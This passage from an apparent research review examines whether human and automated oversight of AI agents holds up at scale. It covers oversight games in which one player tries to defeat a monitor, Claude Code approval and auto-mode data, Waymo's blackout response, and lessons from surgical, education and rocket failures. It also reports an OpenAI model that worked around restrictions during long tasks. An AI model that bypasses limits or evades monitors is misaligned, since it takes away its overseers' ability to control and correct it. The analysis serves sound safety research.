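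They then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. If two steps each succeed 70 percent of the time, both succeed only 49 percent of the time. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7 percent in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. These rates fell further for stronger systems.

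Debate did best because more capable judges performed better, while more capable debaters gained little. Even within this game, the pattern depended on the questions. It held on a set about common misconceptions, but on another set, BoolQ, capability made little difference to either side.

The percentages are not forecasts for deployed agents. In the games, one player always tries to defeat oversight, whereas most actions in an ordinary deployment are harmless. An organisation can also restrict an agent's permissions or undo its mistakes, while the judge in Debate and the inspector in Backdoor Code could only give a verdict. Describing an escape in a story is also much easier than carrying one out. On the other hand, the hidden faults in Backdoor Code were simpler than many real ones. The games are better evidence that the effect of a capability gap varies greatly between tasks.

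Later results also suggest that a model's general ability only partly predicts its skill at oversight. StepGuard, a small model, had an average F1 of 84.1 on single actions, compared with 83.3 for the much larger GPT-5.4. The Gemini probes are smaller still and made about as many errors as far more expensive language models. Specialised training and access to a model's activations can therefore make up for some of the gap in general ability. However, neither study tested an agent that was trying to deceive its monitor, which is the case the games were meant to represent.

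## Records from deployed agents: coding assistants and robotaxis

Companies that run AI agents have logs of what people approved, refused or switched off during ordinary work, whereas in an experiment, researchers decide which harmful actions to plant and who has to judge them. Records from coding assistants and robotaxis show how an oversight design can change after people get used to it or a fleet grows too large for it.

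### Prompts that people approve and prompts they never see

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. It suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish this. If one command in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99 percent of prompts, which is more than Claude Code's users do. Learning whether users reject the right 3 percent requires knowing which commands were harmful, as Anthropic did in its experiment with 1,053 testers.

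Many users have also arranged to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions that the computer carries out directly, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these permissions are very broad. For example, someone who tires of approving small Python scripts can allow all Python scripts at once, including ones that delete folders. Anthropic regards such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing every command. In addition, 25 percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks.

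The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the commands that still produce a prompt. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands a day and at first asks its user to approve 400 of them. After the user writes a few standing permissions, it asks about only 100. The approval rate could be 97 percent both times, even though the user now looks at a quarter as many commands. A company that judged its pilot by the approval rate would not notice the change.

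### How supervision changes with experience

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

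Anthropic thinks that people move from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People who distrusted the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their habits.

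Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of safety checks. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, in 17 percent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent they had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

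Users watching an agent also need enough time to react. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a folder in far less. Long turns are a different problem because the user may leave the desk. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of the agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Claude made these estimates and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical, so people may supervise least closely where an early mistake can affect the most later steps.

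Software engineering accounted for nearly half of those tool uses, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Developers can run and test new code before releasing it, which makes it easier to let the agent work first and check afterwards. Anthropic cautions that this style of supervision may develop more slowly, or differently, where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. A law firm or a hospital therefore can't assume that its staff will come to supervise agents the way programmers do.

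### Comparing harm under manual and automated review

Anthropic also compared sessions in which people approved the agent's actions with sessions in auto mode, its automated monitor. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

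Users chose the mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally do their riskiest work under manual approval, so serious harm could be more common there even if people and the monitor were equally good at stopping it. Other differences could make manual approval look safer. For example, agents tend to work longer in auto mode, which leaves more chances for something to go wrong.

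Looking only at flagged sessions creates another problem. In the invented example below, serious harm is equally common in both modes and the safety systems flag every harmful session. They also flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because longer sessions contain more activity that looks suspicious.

| Invented example | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
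| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The last row matches Anthropic's results even though neither mode is safer. The published figures don't show that this happened, but they don't rule it out. The model that graded the sessions might also miss the same kinds of harm as auto mode's own model, which would make auto mode look better than it was. Anthropic could avoid most of these problems by assigning the mode at random and having people grade a random sample of all sessions.

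The comparison matters outside software because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it used its findings to strengthen the monitor across its products, but the published data all come from Claude Code. Some of the improvements also relied on facts about coding. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the monitor with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. A monitor for an agent that manages a calendar would need other facts, such as which guests work for another company.

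### How far agents run before a person steps in

Developers can limit how much an agent does on its own, regardless of what its users prefer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilots. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68 percent reported that their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent reported fewer than five.

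Teams chose these limits partly because their agents became less reliable on complicated work. Many also let an agent read a system but not change it, or had it work in a test environment first. Some teams deployed agents to their own employees first, since mistakes did less harm there and experts were nearby to catch them. Releasing such an agent to customers would remove both advantages, even if the ten-step limit stayed the same.

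How quickly a team learned about mistakes depended on the task. Coding teams could run automatic tests, but a team whose agent helped clinicians obtain approval from insurers learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. A person who approves one of that agent's steps may have no better information than the agent had.

The survey is better evidence of why teams limit their agents than of how common the limits are. Respondents came largely through the researchers' professional networks, and each system counted once whether it had a hundred users or a million. The answers also date from 2025, and agents have since taken on longer tasks.

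### Monitoring a task that lasts for days

A ten-step limit is no use for a model meant to work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company gave some of its staff access to such a model, the model sometimes worked around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not covered, and the company paused access.

OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. Suppose an office agent copies a customer list into a project folder and later gives an outside contractor access to that folder. A monitor that checks each action separately might allow both. To detect the problem, it would need a record of the first action when checking the second.

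OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole session as it happens. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed low in severity. OpenAI published no catch rate or false alarm rate. The test reused known situations, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform in unfamiliar ones. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention, but a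 few weeks of limited use can't rule out a rare failure.

The new design also relies on the user's judgement after an alert. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If too many remain, users may learn to dismiss the alerts, as they do permission prompts.

### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis that rely on human help have a different problem, because the help may not come in time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can proceed, and waits for a reply.

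Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* obtained.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble | Waymo |
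| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the *Chronicle* that it is still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down | Waymo |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor reports a car blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
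| 8:24 pm | The chief executive writes that all the reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition, which covers cars that can't proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

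Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all these stops. Some cars were waiting in heavy traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. The company also says it can't always tell whether a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Dividing stops by crossings would not give a failure rate, because many stops may have happened away from dark signals. A car that waited ten minutes at a dark signal and then crossed it might also be counted in both totals.

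### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation step as a precaution during its "early deployment" and is now adapting it to the size of its fleet. The step had worked in smaller power cuts, but it depended on only a few cars needing an answer at once. When a blackout hit a third of the city, many cars requested confirmation at the same time.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. Waymo replied that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. These figures date from two months after the power cut, and Waymo's filing does not include the number of assistants working that evening.

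The ratio alone doesn't explain the backlog. If 70 assistants were available and each reply took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. Even if all 1,593 stops had begun within one hour, they would have averaged only 27 a minute. There may have been many more requests than long stops, or replies may have taken much longer than usual. It may also be that few of the assistants could take these requests, since Waymo lets them answer only the types they are certified for. The filing doesn't include the number of requests or the time each one took, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

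Another company's reply to the senator describes a different approach to unanswered requests. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe if no assistant answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. This requirement could keep a backlog of requests from causing a line of stopped vehicles. However, the reply describes how the trucks should behave, not how they have behaved in a blackout, and a car in a crowded junction may have nowhere to pull over.

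Waymo's letter to the senator helps explain why an ordinary day would not have revealed the weakness. The company says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers. A late reply therefore usually makes no difference, but some cars at the dark signals stayed where they were until one came. Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. It expects requests per mile to keep falling as its software improves, and says staffing will change accordingly. As in the earlier queue model, a team sized for ordinary demand may have little capacity to spare when one event makes many cars ask for help at once.

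### What the critics and Waymo conclude

Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, as calling the stoppage an "operational management failure". In his view, Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began having trouble, but the cars' software had not failed. By Waymo's account, the trouble began at about 5 pm, an hour before it suspended the service. The company had an earlier warning at 3 pm, when its own facilities lost power, although its cars were still crossing intersections with dark traffic signals without much difficulty.

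Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote assistance, including a requirement for backup staff in case of a major failure. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that both she and Koopman favour additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size. An operator would then need further approval to grow past that size, even with the same cars in the same city.

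More staff might not have been enough. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith explicitly speculates that the company may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests beyond its capacity. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so helping the first car in a line could have freed several behind it, while answering requests strictly in order might have freed none. Smith wrote this before Waymo filed its account, but the explanation would still fit the arithmetic, because a badly managed queue can grow even when there seem to be enough people to clear it.

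Waymo presents the event as a new challenge that its cars mostly handled well, and it sees no need for new commission rules to address it. It has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests.

Sending fewer confirmation requests should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks. If assistants sometimes stopped a car from driving into danger, the software now has to recognise that danger by itself, though little is lost if they nearly always answered "yes". Waymo's filing does not include how often assistants answered "no", so it can't show how much protection the confirmation step provided.

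The changes are also specific to power cuts. Marking a blackout on the map would not help with a surge in requests that had another cause. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes further gridlock involving Waymo's cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events.

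State regulators approved an expansion of Waymo's robotaxi service in August 2026, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026). In November, the state ordered the company off California's freeways after problems in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

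### What an operator's records leave out

Waymo's logs are probably the best evidence of where its cars were and how long they were stopped. No city employee could have timed stops by 829 cars across a third of San Francisco. The logs are much weaker evidence of how those stops affected other people, because they don't record when an ambulance has to take another route.

In its filing, Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* adds that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case before reaching a Waymo representative. Waymo's count could be correct and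 still leave out most of these delays, because crews can lose time to a car without moving it by hand. San Francisco acknowledged in its own filing that the city's records also could not provide a comprehensive view of how the cars had affected the emergency response.

A log may record that a remote assistant replied without showing whether the reply was right, and statistics on response times don't distinguish quick wrong answers from quick right ones. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

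Another limit is that companies can withhold the records. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes Waymo's initial refusal to release its figures on stalled robotaxis. The company claimed that they were a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for withholding them, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily published the total but still claimed confidentiality for the regular reports it sends to regulators. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

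To judge whether Waymo's changes would be enough for a larger fleet, a regulator would need the time, reason and answer for each request, and the number of assistants available. It could then simulate the evening of 20 December with twice as many cars and estimate how long they would have waited.

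## Field trials of safety and public programmes that were copied or expanded

A regulator who simulates a larger robotaxi fleet has to assume that people would behave as they did with the smaller one. Hospitals, schools and governments have tested similar assumptions by expanding programmes that did well at first or copying them elsewhere, then measuring the results. None of these programmes involved AI agents, but several relied on busy people to check work carefully, as an approval step does.

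### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization wrote a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms aloud the patient's identity and the operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11 to 7 percent. *Surgical checklists* gives these reductions as 47 and 36 percent.

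The Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but both changes could be due to chance.

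The checklist may still have had a modest benefit in Ontario, because the study's margin of error ran from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. That range does rule out anything like the original 47 percent fall. Before the checklist arrived, patients in Ontario were already about half as likely to die as patients at the eight original hospitals. Ontario's hospitals may have been performing easier operations, or already taking many of the precautions on the list. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes at the original hospitals may have contributed to their improvement.

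In an editorial that accompanied the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape offered the simpler explanation that the teams probably weren't really using the checklist, although their hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance. An AI agent's approval log has the same weakness as those reports, because it records clicks and not whether anyone read the requests. A company can copy the approval prompt to a new office in a day, but the staff there won't necessarily read the requests.

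Results elsewhere have also been mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 25 studies. In one American study of about 6,900 operations, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent, but deaths did not fall and no other kind of surgery showed a clear change. The study examined seven kinds of surgery, so if their results were independent, there would be about a 30 percent chance of at least one showing a significant change by luck alone.

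Scotland is the best example of a large benefit across a whole country. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) of about 5.5 million patients, which associated the checklist with a 36.6 percent relative reduction in deaths. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals began introducing the checklist, by 0.069 while they were introducing it, and by 0.019 afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, which makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other parts of that programme may also have helped reduce deaths.

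### Bloodstream infections in Michigan and England

Intensive-care units often give drugs through a central line, a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported on a programme in Michigan that promoted five precautions, including washing hands and removing lines that patients no longer needed. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, 103 units with 85 percent of the state's intensive-care beds completed the programme. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central-line use.

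England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat this success in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011, in a programme called Matching Michigan. The first group of units started with an average of 3.7 infections per 1,000 days. By the end, the average across 215 adult units was 1.48. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look like a success.

However, the units joined in four groups at different times, and those still waiting to join were improving as fast as those already in the programme. Each new group started at about the infection rate the previous group had reached. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were falling just as fast. The evaluators therefore couldn't say how much of the improvement, if any, came from the programme.

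A company could introduce a new monitor one department at a time in the same way. If harmful actions fell just as fast in departments that didn't have the monitor yet, the cause might be something else, such as an improved model from the vendor.

*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) investigated why the English programme had added so little. The researchers spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive-care units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. The recommended procedures were much the same in Michigan and England, but the circumstances and the work around them differed.

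| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per 1,000 days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 in the first group |
| The recommended procedures | new to the units | government policy since 2007 |
| Opening weeks | six weeks of weekly conference calls | training in data collection |
| Meetings | all units, every six months | two training events for each group |
| Who counted infections | infection-control staff from outside the unit, at the organisers' request | each unit chose its own method |
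| Who led | a university and the state hospital association | a government agency |

Staff in only one of the 17 participating units thought the Matching Michigan programme had transformed their work. In five units it reinforced efforts already under way, and in the other 11, staff gave it little credit. Many saw it as another order from above about a problem they had already solved. In one unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Staff in only eight units understood that they should use the checklist while inserting a line, and only two units consistently used it that way.

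In the unit that changed most, the new data showed an infection rate that shocked the staff. Senior doctors then had nurses watch them insert lines and encouraged the nurses to interrupt if they saw a mistake. Some other units with high rates dismissed the figures as bad data. A junior employee who reviews an agent's requests on behalf of a director may need similar backing from senior staff to refuse one.

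The ethnographic evidence has limits. The researchers visited each unit at one point in time and relied partly on what staff believed had influenced them. One of the four researchers had been the programme's senior clinical lead. Nobody had done a similar study in Michigan at the time, so they compared England with a theory of Michigan's success worked out afterwards. The calls and meetings may have mattered less than the theory suggests.

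The difference between the Michigan and England results may be smaller than it looks. Units waiting to join in England knew about the programme and may have started improving early, which would hide some of its effect. The Michigan study had no control group, so a general decline in infections could have contributed to its success. But Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. The programme could therefore work in a new place, even though England's version had no clear additional effect.

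### The same contract with two employers

The hospitals in Ontario and England differed from the original ones in many ways, whereas an experiment in Kenya changed mainly the organisation in charge. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) studied 192 state primary schools. They randomly assigned 64 to receive an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract through the government, 64 to receive one through the charity World Vision, and 64 to receive none. The contracts were the same, and in principle a school could replace a teacher who performed badly.

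After about 17 months, test scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in schools without the extra teacher. That would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. In the government's schools, the effect was close to zero. But these figures depend on an adjustment for the schools' earlier scores:

| Effect on test scores, in standard deviations | Charity | Government | Difference |
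|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted for earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Change over time within schools | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

The government's schools happened to start with higher scores, so simply comparing scores at the end made its programme look better than it was. The researchers found no sign of interference with the random selection, and adjusting for a chance imbalance is normal practice. Still, the difference between the two employers is less certain than the headline result suggests.

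The government hired teachers with slightly more education than the charity did, so a lack of qualifications is an unlikely explanation. But it paid them an average of three months late, compared with two for the charity, and made fewer monitoring visits.

The expansion also provoked a national strike, which a small pilot would probably not have done. While the experiment was running, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and went on strike, and the government eventually gave those teachers permanent jobs. The experiment's teachers were not part of the deal, but 38 percent of those working for the government thought the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of those working for the charity. If the government's teachers expected permanent jobs too, they had less reason to worry about losing their contracts.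 Bold and colleagues attribute about half of the gap between the employers to the union backlash, though the estimate rests on correlations among a small number of teachers.

The government may have been capable of running the programme well. In one version, officials hired the teachers centrally, paid them more and trained school committees to supervise them. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations, although the researchers tested this version in only four schools. The national programme left out the training. It most resembled another four-school version, in which scores appeared to fall, though that result could be due to chance.

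A developer's own engineers may oversee an AI agent during its pilot and then hand that oversight to a customer's ordinary staff. To test the effect of this change before expanding, a company could have the future operating team run a randomly chosen half of the pilot sites and compare the two teams' catch rates.

The employer probably matters more for some parts of an oversight design than others. Bold and colleagues suggest that a government would have less trouble expanding a programme that supplied textbooks or buildings, because those don't depend on what employees expect to happen to their jobs. They also cite mass deworming campaigns as successful expansions by governments. A spending limit in an agent's code is similar, because once it is set correctly, it doesn't weaken when reviewers are paid late.

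### Nudges and missing results

A programme can also appear to lose its effect because researchers published only the best early results. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) found strong evidence of this in research on nudges. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a clearer letter about a savings plan. It leaves the options and financial incentives largely unchanged.

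"RCTs to Scale" compared 26 trials of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice or message is presented, from academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points. In the government trials, which covered 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. The nudge units had kept a record of every trial, including those that found no effect, so nobody could have selected only the successful ones.

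Selection has a large effect when trials are small. In the journals, a typical group receiving a nudge had 484 people, and a typical trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 6.3 points. Under the standard formula, that effect is about 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error is about 2.25 points. A result normally has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 4.4 points, to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 1.4 points, every significant positive result from a trial of that size would exaggerate it at least threefold.

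DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials without a significant result were a tenth as likely to be published as trials with one. Journals may have rejected some of them, and researchers may never have written up others. Correcting for this reduced the average effect in the academic trials from 8.7 points to 3.9, which removes about two thirds of the 7.3-point gap. The share was 77 percent in other versions of their model, but all these estimates have wide margins of error because there were few academic trials.

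They also simulated what each set of nudges would appear to achieve under different conditions:

| Average effect, in percentage points | All results published | Most non-significant trials missing |
|---|---|---|
| Academic nudges, small samples | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Academic nudges, large samples | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Government nudges, small samples | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Government nudges, large samples | 1.4 | 2.4 |

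Small samples alone don't change the average, because results that are too low balance those that are too high. But when the low results are missing, the average is too high, and small samples make the exaggeration worse.

Differences between the nudges explain most of the remaining gap. Academics more often approached people in person or redesigned the choice itself, and both were associated with larger effects. This part of the gap may be a real result of scale, since a government can email millions of people but can't easily visit them all. The rest could be due to chance.

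The people who run nudge units predicted the average effect in the government trials more realistically than the academics did. The typical practitioner predicted 1.95 points, and the typical academic predicted 4.0.

A company that sells monitors for AI agents also has a reason to publish only its best evaluations. If a customer then finds a lower catch rate than the published one, the monitor may never have been that good. The customer should ask for the results of every evaluation the company ran before blaming the new setting.

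### Pilot sites that are not typical

Even a complete set of early results can be misleading if the first sites were unusually favourable. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied a programme in which the American company Opower sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Opower tested it in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the results at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high.

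A World Bank blog post explains that the first ten sites provided data on 512,000 households. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly, so a larger sample from the same places would not have removed the bias. Reweighting the results by the mix of households would not fully correct for it either, because it's hard to measure every reason a site might volunteer.

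Departments that volunteer to pilot an AI agent may have more patient managers, tidier records and staff who enjoy testing new software. Choosing the pilot departments by lottery from all those that will eventually use the agent would avoid this bias. If that isn't practical, the company could at least include a few reluctant departments.

Allcott found that utilities also tended to start with the households that used the most energy, so the average effect fell when they expanded the programme to others. Something similar could happen if a bank first assigned reviewers to an agent's riskiest payments and later extended the review to smaller ones. Each reviewer would prevent less harm on average, even if they worked as carefully as before. The bank should then ask whether reviewing the smaller payments is worth the cost, rather than assume its reviewers have become careless.

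### Applying these results to AI agents

These trials give a company good reason to doubt that a human approval step will keep the catch rate it had in a pilot, but the company can't use them to predict how far the rate will fall. In the government trials, nudges had about a sixth of the effect reported in academic publications. That ratio depends on how academics choose and publish trials of nudges, so it shouldn't be applied to a monitor's catch rate.

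We can also learn little from the trials about automated monitors. A hospital can adopt a checklist without using it, but a company can copy a monitor's software exactly and run it on every action. The monitor may still fail because its inputs have changed, as in the experiments with long prompts. Surgical teams and teachers also didn't face anyone who studied the safeguards and tried to get around them, as an attacker might with an AI agent.

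The five comparisons can't show how often expansion fails, either. They are well known partly because the second result was disappointing, and a programme that kept working would have attracted less attention. To estimate the failure rate for agent oversight, researchers would need something like the nudge units' records: a list of every pilot, made before anyone knew the results, with the same measurements before and after each expansion.

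## Accident investigations and inquiries into reused designs

Field trials can measure how much a programme's effect shrinks when it moves to a new setting, but they rarely show which operating assumption failed. Accident investigators can often identify that assumption because they have the wreckage, logs and witnesses from a single failure. The engineers or officials behind a European rocket, a Canadian radiotherapy machine and an Australian welfare system had each reused something that had worked well before, and all three systems did serious damage.

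### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the rocket Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight. The fault lay in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's direction and movement. Engineers had taken it almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked well. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced what happened:

1. Part of the unit's software aligned it before lift-off, on the basis that the rocket was standing still. The results meant nothing in flight, but the software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart after a late pause in the countdown, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.
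2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a number in this calculation grew much larger than anyone had expected.
3. The software tried to convert the number to a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The number didn't fit, and this caused an error.
4. The specification required the unit to shut down after any error. The backup unit stopped first, and the active one, which ran the same software, stopped about a twentieth of a second later.
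5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

The design relied on the rocket gaining horizontal speed slowly in its first 40 seconds, which Ariane 5 did not do. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values had physical limits or a large safety margin. Horizontal speed was one of the three, and the reasoning held for it only on Ariane 4.

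The Board concluded that the supplier could have exposed the failure in a ground test by feeding the unit simulated signals for Ariane 5's planned flight path. But the project partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of the unit's requirements. Later simulations of the whole rocket used a software model in place of the real unit, partly because engineers considered the unit already fully qualified.

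The backup was useless because its designers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. A second copy of an AI monitor would also be useless as a backup if an unfamiliar input caused both to fail.

Whether a system should shut down after a fault also depends on the setting. An office agent can usually stop when its monitor fails and wait for an engineer. A rocket in flight can't, so the Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. Robotaxis can stop, but those that did so in San Francisco blocked other traffic.

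### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed its history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Its manufacturer, AECL, had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with hardware interlocks, which are physical devices that keep the beam off when the machine is in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the earlier software but left out many of the interlocks and relied on software instead.

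One fault depended on how fast the operator typed. If she chose the wrong type of beam and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software could fail to register the correction. The machine could then deliver a far stronger beam than the doctor had prescribed. Slow typists never triggered the fault, so it was most likely to appear once operators had gained experience.

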